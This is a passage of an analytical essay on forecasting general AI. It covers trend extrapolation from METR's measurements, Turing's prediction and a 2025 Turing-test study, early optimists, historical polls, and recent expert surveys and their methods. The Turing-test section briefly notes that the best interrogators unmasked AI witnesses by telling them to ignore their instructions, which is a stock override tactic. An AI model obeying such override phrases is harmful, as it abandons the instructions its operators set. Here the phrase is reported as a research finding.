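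Others expect slower progress. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and thinks some forecasters have overreacted to METR's report. Naam argues that the records from OpenAI and Google contradict the forecasts of imminent superintelligence. The records show that people remain central to research, but the rise from 23% to 46% in seven months gives little reason to expect that they will stay central for decades.

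### How far ahead the trends can be read

Extending recent trends by a year or two has worked fairly well, and the errors have mostly been underestimates. In early 2025 METR measured a time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A doubling every seven months would have given about three hours a year later, but METR measured at least 16 hours. In January 2026 a METR employee, who wrote Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, made forecasts for the end of that year, and within weeks those for software engineering looked much too conservative.

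These trends are regular in the short term partly because companies have already ordered the chips and begun building the data centres for the next few years, and have identified many of the improvements they plan to try. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that trends in computing and investment have predictive value. They also warn that the field has no resolved forecasts it can use to check how well its methods work for general AI.

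Laplace's rule shows how quickly confidence in a trend should fall the further we extrapolate it. If a trend has lasted n years and we know nothing else about it, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) that it will last m more. A trend that began in 2019 has an 80% chance of lasting two more years and a 14% chance of lasting 50. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, did hold for more than 50 years, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with it. But engineers could count the components on every chip, whereas METR had to change its tasks twice within two years of its first paper to keep measuring progress.

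The time horizon can't keep doubling every four months until 2076. After ten years it would exceed eight million working years, and nobody could time a person on a task that long. If software tasks are a good guide to general ability and progress doesn't slow sharply, general cognitive AI should arrive long before 2076. Even at the slow pace of the 80% horizon in OpenAI's records, it should arrive by about 2047. If it hasn't arrived by 2050, at least one of those assumptions was wrong, and the doubling times of the 2020s will be little help in forecasting the remaining 26 years.

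## Forecasts made before 2012 and how they turned out

Some forecasts that looked about 50 years ahead are now old enough to check. The best known is by the British mathematician Alan Turing.

### Turing's fifty years

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then has to say which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, or around 2000, a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes.

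He also said this would take a computer with a memory of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes. At his rate of 1,000 digits of program a day, filling that memory by hand would take 60 people the whole fifty years, so he suggested building a simpler machine that could learn and then teaching it like a child. Many home computers had that much memory by 2000, as he predicted, and he was right about learning, but the programs of 2000 were very bad at his game. One model that later succeeded, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 binary digits each, they fill about 6,500 times the memory he allowed.

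The first widely reported claim that a program had passed the Turing test came in 2014, when a chatbot convinced 10 of 30 judges at an event in London that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and the gaps in its knowledge, and few researchers accepted the result.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a much more careful test with 126 students and 158 online workers. In each of 1,023 games, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. Two language models had minimal instructions in some games and a detailed persona in others. The persona was an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses some slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words. For comparison, the test included GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot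 from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators took the AI for the human.

| AI system | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

With the persona, both models easily beat Turing's 30% with both groups, but without it they did so only with the online workers. When they used the persona, both models also met Jones and Bergen's stricter standard, under which a model passes if interrogators can't pick out the human more reliably than by guessing.

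On Turing's own terms, his forecast came true in about 2025, after 75 years instead of 50. Jones and Bergen had already found that people took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, which could support a slightly earlier date, but their test was easier because the interrogator talked to only one party and had nobody to compare it with. In side-by-side tests of older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

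The result also holds in Finnish. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a test in which the judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The percentages are rough with only 36 games, but 44% wrong is well above the 30% Turing predicted.

### What passing the test shows

Turing's 30% is a low threshold. ELIZA works by simple rules, such as turning a user's statement into a question, and it came within two games of 30% among the online workers. Some people chose it as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

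Interrogators also seldom tested intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing things was one of the better clues that a witness was human, so a model had to hide much of its knowledge. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, and that intelligence is no longer enough to pass it.

It is harder to decide whether the persona was just a superficial trick. Jones and Bergen argue that style alone can't explain the whole result, because the model had to seem more human than a real person in every game it won. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the persona doubled GPT-4.5's overall success rate, from 36% to 73%, without giving the model any new ability. A perfect imitation of a person would win about half its games, so at 73% GPT-4.5 matched the interrogators' idea of a person better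 than actual people did.

Experts, or interrogators with more time and a cash prize, might do better than those in the 2025 test. The most accurate interrogators in that test said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, Turing said that a machine would need at least 100 years to stand a chance in a harder version, with no questions barred. That forecast would be wrong if a machine managed this before 2052, and it is much closer to a forecast of general AI than his forecast about five-minute chats.

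### Simon's twenty years

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. This is close to the strictest of the three thresholds, which includes physical work, although Simon was writing about ability and not cost. Machines could not do all such work in 1985 and still cannot in 2026, so the forecast is more than 40 years late.

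Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, though he later denied having said it.

These men had seen programs do things that had previously required intelligent people. In 1956 the Logic Theorist, which Simon wrote with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, proved 38 of the 52 theorems in one chapter of a famous work on logic. The next year Simon told an audience that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", according to Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* Many early researchers also believed they would find out within a few years how the human mind works, and could then copy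 it.

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) describes three later successes. One program learned to play draughts far better than its author, another solved school algebra problems written in English, and a third identified certain organic compounds better than postdoctoral chemists. A handful of people had done this in 15 years, so it was natural to expect the rest to follow in another 20.

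The mistake was to treat success on narrow problems as progress on general ones. Most of these programs searched through possible sequences of steps, which works only when there are few sequences. If each step offers b options and a solution takes d steps, there are bᵈ sequences. With ten options per step, a four-step problem has 10,000 sequences and a 20-step problem has 10²⁰. Because of this growth, which researchers called the combinatorial explosion, a program could do well on a small version of a problem and be useless on the full one.

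People often avoid such searches by seeing the problem differently. Michie gives the example of trying to cover a chessboard with dominoes after two opposite corners have been removed. Each domino covers two adjacent squares, so the remaining 62 squares would need 31 dominoes. A program that tries every arrangement faces an enormous search. A person may notice that the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Since every domino covers one square of each colour, the task is impossible. Programs of the time could use such an insight if somebody supplied it, but couldn't find it themselves.

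Everyday tasks also require much more knowledge than the early problems did. Michie points out that the Apollo computer could guide a spacecraft to the Moon with a few equations because its world was simple and predictable. A trip to the tobacconist is much harder to program, since the stairs may be blocked, the door locked or the weather wet. Household robots still have trouble walking and handling objects. Michie observes that people mistake these skills for easy ones because a lifetime of practice has made everyone a grandmaster at them.

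Simon also made narrower forecasts, which are easier to check. In 1957 he expected that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, and in 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. Both achievements came about 30 years after his deadline. The programs were specialised, so Simon would still have been wrong about general AI even if both had arrived on time.

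### Michie's poll of 1972

Simon and Minsky were not typical of their field. Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher, published the results of a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. The respondents estimated how many years would pass before a computing system showed adult human-level intelligence.

| Years from 1972 | Respondents | Share of answers |
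|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 17 | 27% |
| 50 | 19 | 31% |
| More than 50 | 25 | 40% |

The numbers of respondents come from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Müller and Bostrom read the numbers off Michie's graph and labelled them as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are almost certainly counts of people. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, counts 63 respondents.

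The 18 people who chose 20 years or less had been proved wrong by 1992. Those who chose 50 years predicted 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Morris and colleagues rated even the September 2023 version of ChatGPT as only "emerging", so these respondents were wrong too. If the systems of late 2026 meet the typical-adult threshold, which is a close call, the error was about four years. The 25 who chose more than 50 years have been right so far, but their answer is hard to get wrong because it has no latest date.

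The middle respondent chose 50 years, a far better forecast than Simon's. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that later surveys typically gave shorter estimates of 30 to 40 years. She concludes that AI researchers may have been wildly optimistic at the start but soon stopped. She also warns that the poll offered few options, so someone who expected 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

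A good median doesn't show that the respondents knew how to forecast AI. Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting its progress, so he could only record opinions. These ranged from 10 years to more than 50, and a spread that wide was likely to include something close to the truth.

### The AI@50 poll of 2006

Opinion had become much more pessimistic by 2006, at least at AI@50, a meeting Dartmouth College held to mark the 50th anniversary of AI's founding conference there. In one vote, the audience chose the earliest date at which they expected machines to be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom obtained the counts from the organisers.

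| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 6 | 5% |
| 11 to 25 years | 3 | 2% |
| 26 to 50 years | 14 | 11% |
| More than 50 years | 50 | 41% |
| Never | 50 | 41% |

Of the 123 voters, 100 (81%) said "more than 50 years" or "never". The audience included graduate students as well as prominent researchers and the surviving members of the 1956 conference. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's view that many voters were probably students, and that some may have thought the question covered consciousness.

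The wording seems to have mattered a great deal. It echoed the conjecture in the proposal for the 1956 conference that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence (Moor, 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*), and "every" sets a demanding standard. On the same day, the audience voted on when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and only 14% answered "never". Reports that quote the 41% as the share of experts who thought general AI impossible should also quote the 14%.

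Most of these answers can't be scored yet, because the 50-year mark falls in 2056 and "never" can be disproved but not confirmed. The six people who said "within 10 years" were shown to be wrong in 2016.

Forecasts also depend on who is surveyed. Müller and Bostrom describe two small surveys from the next few years that gave very different results. At a 2009 conference for people working directly on general AI, 21 participants estimated when a machine would have a 50% chance of reaching certain milestones. Their median dates were 2030 for passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. At a 2011 conference on machine intelligence, the equivalent date for human-level AI was 2050 among 35 participants. People who believe general AI is close are more likely to attend such meetings, so none of these groups can represent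 the whole field.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

Individual predictions outnumber old polls. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong and the researcher Kaj Sotala analysed 257 statements about the future of AI, going back to 1950. They found that 95 of them gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if a prediction gave a range, the 50% year if it gave probabilities, and the median answer if it came from a group of experts. Some predictions were about AI somewhat below or above human level, and he used their dates unchanged. He also had to interpret phrases like "within thirty years", so someone else might have recorded different years.

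The analysis reached three main conclusions:

1. Predictions disagreed widely, often by 50 years or more.
2. They clustered at 16 to 25 years ahead. Of 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 fell in that range (34%), as did 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert" (39%).
3. Experts and non-experts looked almost identical, and both resembled the 15 predictions that had already failed.

Armstrong and Sotala's data didn't support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the person's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those put AI's arrival within five years of the expected death.

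The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, with "expert authority" as one of the options. An expert who gave a detailed argument could therefore count as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong reclassified the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

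| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Researchers working directly on general AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose 10 to 25 years, though each group was small. The difference doesn't show who was right, because optimists may be more likely to go into that kind of work.

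The collection has other faults. Armstrong's rule for groups counts Michie's poll of 67 people as one prediction, with the same weight as a journalist's guess. Grace found that the poll also seems to appear twice under different names, and that the collection has only 11 other predictions from before 1980. Most of the predictions are public statements, which tend to be more optimistic than survey answers.

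The cluster at about 20 years remains after these corrections, though it is weaker among ordinary AI researchers. A date that keeps moving isn't always a sign of bad reasoning, even though it has become a standard joke that AI is always 20 years away. Suppose someone believes that general AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance of no success in 20 years is then 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so this person will keep saying "20 years" until general AI arrives. After 60 years without success, the belief starts to look doubtful, because such a long wait had only a 1 in 8 chance (½ × ½ × ½). A careful forecaster would have lowered the yearly chance by then, unless other evidence had raised it.

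### Errors in both directions

The best-known failed forecasts expected progress too early, but others expected it far too late. In 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans at Go. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players 19 years later, in 2016. The enthusiasts at the 2009 conference didn't expect a machine to pass the Turing test until 2040. If they had in mind a test like Jones and Bergen's, their forecast was about 15 years too late. Kurzweil predicted a pass by 2029, which looks right for the five-minute version, though his well-known bet requires two-hour interviews.

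Armstrong and Sotala suggest that such dates are hard to get right partly because progress that needs a new insight is much harder to predict than progress by steady work, which project managers can often predict. They note that mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved. Anyone who forecasts general AI as a matter of steady work should therefore show that it needs no new insight, but the forecasts in the collection often did not.

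Lack of feedback is another reason to expect experts to do badly. Research on expert judgement finds that people become reliable when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. General AI would arrive only once, and a researcher who predicts it 30 years ahead won't find out whether the prediction was right until near the end of a career. People who say general AI is far away have the same problem. The voters at AI@50 who chose "never" or "more than 50 years" had heard about decades of failed promises, which gave them a reason to distrust Simon's method but no evidence for any particular later date.

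The errors can still give a rough idea of how uncertain a 50-year forecast should be. Turing predicted 50 years and it took 75, a factor of 1.5. The 2009 group expected the same achievement in 31 years and it took 16, a factor of about 0.5. Applying these factors to IBM researchers' 2019 forecast of "around 50 years" gives 2094 and 2045. Two cases are far too few to set proper limits, and both concern a conversation game that is much easier than general AI. But even errors of this ordinary size could put the date anywhere from well inside the 50-year window to 18 years beyond it.

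## What experts and forecasters have said since 2012

Michie's poll and the vote at AI@50 each recorded the opinion of a small group once. Since 2012, researchers have asked larger groups much the same question several times, so we can also see how opinion changes.

### The main surveys

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups: people at a conference on the theory of AI, people at meetings on general AI, members of the Greek AI society, and the 100 most cited AI researchers. Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives its main results.

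The newest survey comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel. Its experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey round of April and May 2026.

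| Who answered | When | Number (response rate) | Event | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four groups of AI researchers | 2012–2013 | 170 (31%) | A machine "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | 2040 |
| Authors of AI papers | 2016 | 352 (21%) | HLMI: "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | 2061 |
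| Same | June–August 2022 | 738 (17%) | HLMI | 2060 |
| Same, from more venues | October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | HLMI | 2047 |
| Same | December 2024 | 1,580 after screening (10%) | HLMI | 2042 |
| Panel of experts | April–May 2026 | Standing panel, so no comparable rate | More than half the panel will agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Müller and Bostrom also used the term high-level machine intelligence, but theirs only had to match a typical person in most professions. AI Impacts' HLMI must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That difference could explain why the date from AI Impacts' 2016 survey is 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's. The gap may also exist because 72 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from meetings on general AI. That group's median was 2040, compared with 2050 for the most cited researchers.

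The institute's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The definition doesn't require a robot, and it allows running costs of up to five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. A system could therefore count as AGI and still miss the labour threshold for cognitive work, because employers would lose money by using it.

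The AI Impacts dates hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included the launch of ChatGPT. They moved another five years by December 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that almost all the questions stayed the same, so new wording can't account for the change. Nor can the wider choice of venues in 2023, since authors from the two original conferences gave very similar answers to the full sample. (Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, a year earlier than the paper.)

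AI Impacts told respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption. Their HLMI dates therefore don't account for disruptions such as a world war, and forecasts that did should be somewhat later.

### From individual answers to one curve

Each respondent in an AI Impacts survey gives three pairs of years and probabilities, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each set of three, using the gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times. For respondent i, the probability that HLMI arrives within t years is

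F_i(t) = (1 / (Γ(k_i) θ_iᵏⁱ)) ∫₀ᵗ x^(k_i − 1) e^(−x/θ_i) dx

Here k_i controls the shape of the curve and θ_i stretches it over a longer or shorter time. The factor in front, which contains the gamma function Γ, makes the total probability 1. Grace and colleagues then average the curves of all N respondents:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

The reported date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which may differ from the middle respondent's date. Suppose three people each think HLMI has a steady chance of arriving every year (k = 1), and their 50% dates are 10, 20 and 1,000 years away. The middle answer is 20 years, but the average doesn't reach 50% until year 28. After 50 years, the average is only 61%, although two of the three people put the chance above 80%.

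A few strong sceptics can therefore keep the later part of the curve low. The method also can't fully represent someone who thinks HLMI will never arrive, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement.

### How much probability falls before 2076

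The 50% year alone doesn't give the chance of general AI within 50 years, but the surveys include other points on the probability curve that allow rough estimates.

| Survey and event | Points on the curve | Chance by 2076 |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013, most professions | 10% by 2022, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 | About 90% |
| 2023, HLMI | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | More than 50%, probably less than 78% |
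| 2023, FAOL | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | About 33% |
| December 2024, HLMI | 50% by 2042 | More than 50% |
| December 2024, FAOL | 50% by 2098 | Less than 50% |
| 2026, the panel's AGI | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065 | About 66% |

The estimates for the 2023 survey assume the same chance each year, so if the 50% point is m years away, the probability within t years is 1 − 0.5^(t/m). For HLMI, m is 24 and 2076 is 53 years after the survey, which gives 78%. This curve also passes close to the 10% point. But 2076 is later than both known points, and the sceptics in the sample probably make the real curve flatter by then. The estimate for FAOL is more reliable because 2076 lies between its two known points.

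The 2026 panel's answers imply a 60% chance by 2065 (80% × 75%). The remaining 20 points fall between 2065 and 2100, and spreading them evenly over those years gives about 66% by 2076. These figures are approximate because they combine median answers to two separate questions.

The panel's question is also about what panelists will agree on, not directly about what AI will be able to do. Panelists might disagree about AGI for years after a system met the definition, as people did about GPT-6 Astra, so a forecast of their agreement could give a later date than a forecast of the technology.

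In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists to estimate what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that reality had most closely matched a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the claim. According to a reader's comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its wording after criticism. The two statements differ because someone could be certain that progress won't be rapid and still expect 23% of the panel to say it was.

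### Every task, or every occupation

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task, by 2047. They gave a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), meaning machines that can do every occupation, by 2116. If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so HLMI can't come before FAOL. Yet the respondents' dates put HLMI 69 years earlier.

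Every round showed a gap, of 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 56 in December 2024. AI Impacts puts the two questions to different, randomly chosen respondents, so no respondent has to notice that the answers conflict. The random selection also makes it unlikely that the gap arose because one group happened to be more optimistic.

Sarma and colleagues explain the gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) by saying that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. This is a mistake, because both questions include the instruction to think about "feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. They note that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues undisrupted, and that the FAOL question came after several others. Respondents first gave dates for machines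 that could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable.

That last step seems the most likely explanation. Someone who has just imagined the hardest job to automate will have a specific obstacle in mind, perhaps a plumber's work in an old house. "Every task" is more abstract, and an AI researcher may picture the tasks people do at a computer. If so, the HLMI date is closer to a forecast for cognitive work than its definition suggests, and the FAOL date better reflects what researchers expect when physical work is included. This is a guess, and nobody has tested it.

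The estimates also depend on the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The others gave the probability that it would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the 50% point was 2040 for those who gave years and 2057 for those who gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups.

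Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area had happened since they began working in it. Extrapolating that pace gave a median of 19 years until human-level performance in those areas. This is much closer to the 24 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) than to the 93 years for full automation of labour (FAOL), though it covers areas of AI research and not every human occupation.

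Most respondents probably had no settled views about the date, so the form of a question could sway their answers. Only 7.6% of the 2023 sample said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Their answers are still informed guesses, because they know the technology well, but we can learn little from a difference of five or ten years between two surveys with different wording.

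### Why doubts about scaling fit a date before 2076

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This does not necessarily contradict the dates above, because the question covered only that route to AGI, and not whether researchers would find another by a given date.

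Suppose a researcher gives current approaches a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2076. If they fail, she thinks there is a 50% chance that new methods will succeed by then. Her total is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, or 60%

She would belong to the 76% and still expect AGI within 50 years. She doubts how far present methods can go, while the surveys of dates also cover anything people might invent in that time.

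A small poll from October 2026 shows that researchers do combine these views. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training.

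In that poll, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible. But 52.4% said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and 19.4% thought current methods were enough. Of the 103 respondents, 68 thought AGI was already here or would arrive within five years, and 54 thought it needed a breakthrough, so at least 19 must have held both views. If their answers were consistent, those people expected the breakthrough soon.

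### How recent forecasts have turned out

Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, but forecasters have also predicted test scores and other near-term events, and several of these forecasts were much too cautious. In 2021, professional forecasters expected the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

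In spring 2026 the institute's panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. Naam later gave a figure of 4 hours for the same model, which is above all three medians.

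The panel's longer forecast on the same measure also looks slow. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings, which would take less than six months at the recent pace of METR's trend and a little over two years at the pace of the 80% horizon in OpenAI's records. The experts' date therefore implies that progress will slow to below even the pace in OpenAI's records.

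In 2023, respondents to an AI Impacts survey expected AI to be able to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem.

That proof is also relevant to a question the institute's panel answered in 2025: how likely is AI to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040? These problems are a list of famous problems from the Clay Mathematics Institute that includes the Riemann hypothesis. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the top quarter of experts put the chance at 81% or more, and the bottom quarter at 30% or less. Because assistance counts, Alpöge's part in the work doesn't rule out a "yes".

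The timing still depends on what counts as solved. If a valid proof is enough, the event happened 14 years before the deadline. If the Clay Institute must first recognise the solution, its two-year rule means the answer can't come before late 2028, which would still leave more than a decade.

A standard way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, with lower scores being better. If the event happens, the outcome counts as 1, so a forecast of 81% scores 0.04 and one of 30% scores 0.49. A single event can't show that the cautious experts were unreasonable, because events with a 30% chance do happen. But this is another case in which progress on mathematics was faster than most experts expected.

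For other kinds of work, experts have expected automation too early. AI Impacts asked about 18 tasks in 2016 and again in later rounds, and the expected dates moved later for 15 of them, as did the dates for replacing truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople. The 2016 respondents expected machines to be able to drive trucks by 2027. Forecasters who correct for these errors should move their dates for mathematics and programming earlier, but they have no good reason to do the same for physical work.

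### Company leaders, crowds and sceptics

The heads of AI companies and laboratories give much earlier dates than the surveys. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including devising new scientific theories and composing symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

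Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with that forecast and thought it was too early to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. His minimal AGI is close to the typical-adult threshold, the easiest of the three to reach. His forecast has stayed around 2028 for more than a decade, whereas the old forecast of "20 years away" kept moving later.

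Demis Hassabis shortened his forecast for AGI twice in 2026. In January he said it was five to ten years away, and in May he put it at about 2030, give or take a year. By October his estimate was two to three years (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). He said some of his urgent language was meant to get governments, economists and the public to take the technology more seriously.

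Hassabis's definition of general intelligence makes the early date more surprising. In January he said it required all the cognitive abilities people have, including the ability to come up with something like general relativity or a new genre of art. He also included physical intelligence, and said robots were still far from it. If he still uses this definition, his October forecast requires robots to improve enormously in three years. He may now mean only cognitive work, in which case part of the change in his forecast comes from the narrower definition. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) compared the January and May forecasts and agreed with the more cautious January one.

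Crowd forecasts give dates between those of the laboratories and those of the surveys. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, the median for general AI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. In July 2026 the median for the first general AI system was October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters. To qualify, the system must have some robotic abilities, including assembling a model car. The median for "weakly general" AI, a separate question that requires no robotics, was August 2028. In 2023 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, gave a median of 2043 for general AI.

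The best-known long-range sceptic is Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he reviews every year. He predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He wrote "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050, for a robot that understood its own existence or understood people as a six-year-old does.

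In 2018, the writer Martin Ford asked 18 AI researchers and entrepreneurs when AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving. The average answer was 2099, and the latest was Brooks's, at 2200. If the chance is the same every year from 2018, even Brooks's date implies about a 20% chance of general AI by 2076, the end of the 50-year window.

Marcus and Hassabis disagree about a much shorter period than 50 years. Marcus wrote that AGI would not arrive this decade, which is compatible with a high probability of AGI by 2076. Their dispute is mainly about timing and methods, so reports that present them as opposites on whether AGI is possible misrepresent it.

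### Selection and incentives

The people who run AI companies need investors and customers, and predicting general AI in two years helps them attract both. Their employees have a similar interest. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, advised people to be suspicious of what she said because a laboratory pays her.

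Sceptics have incentives too. Researchers who have spent their careers on other methods gain if large language models disappoint, and critics who write newsletters need material. Sceptics have less money at stake, but these interests can still affect what they notice. Incentives are a reason to prefer forecasts, from either side, with dates and definitions that other people can check, such as Brooks's list.

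Company researchers have the advantage of seeing models months before anyone else, as Alpöge did with Claude. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They found that academics were more sceptical than company researchers that AI research by AI would lead to explosive growth. The interviews can't show whether the company researchers knew more or had chosen employers who shared their expectations.

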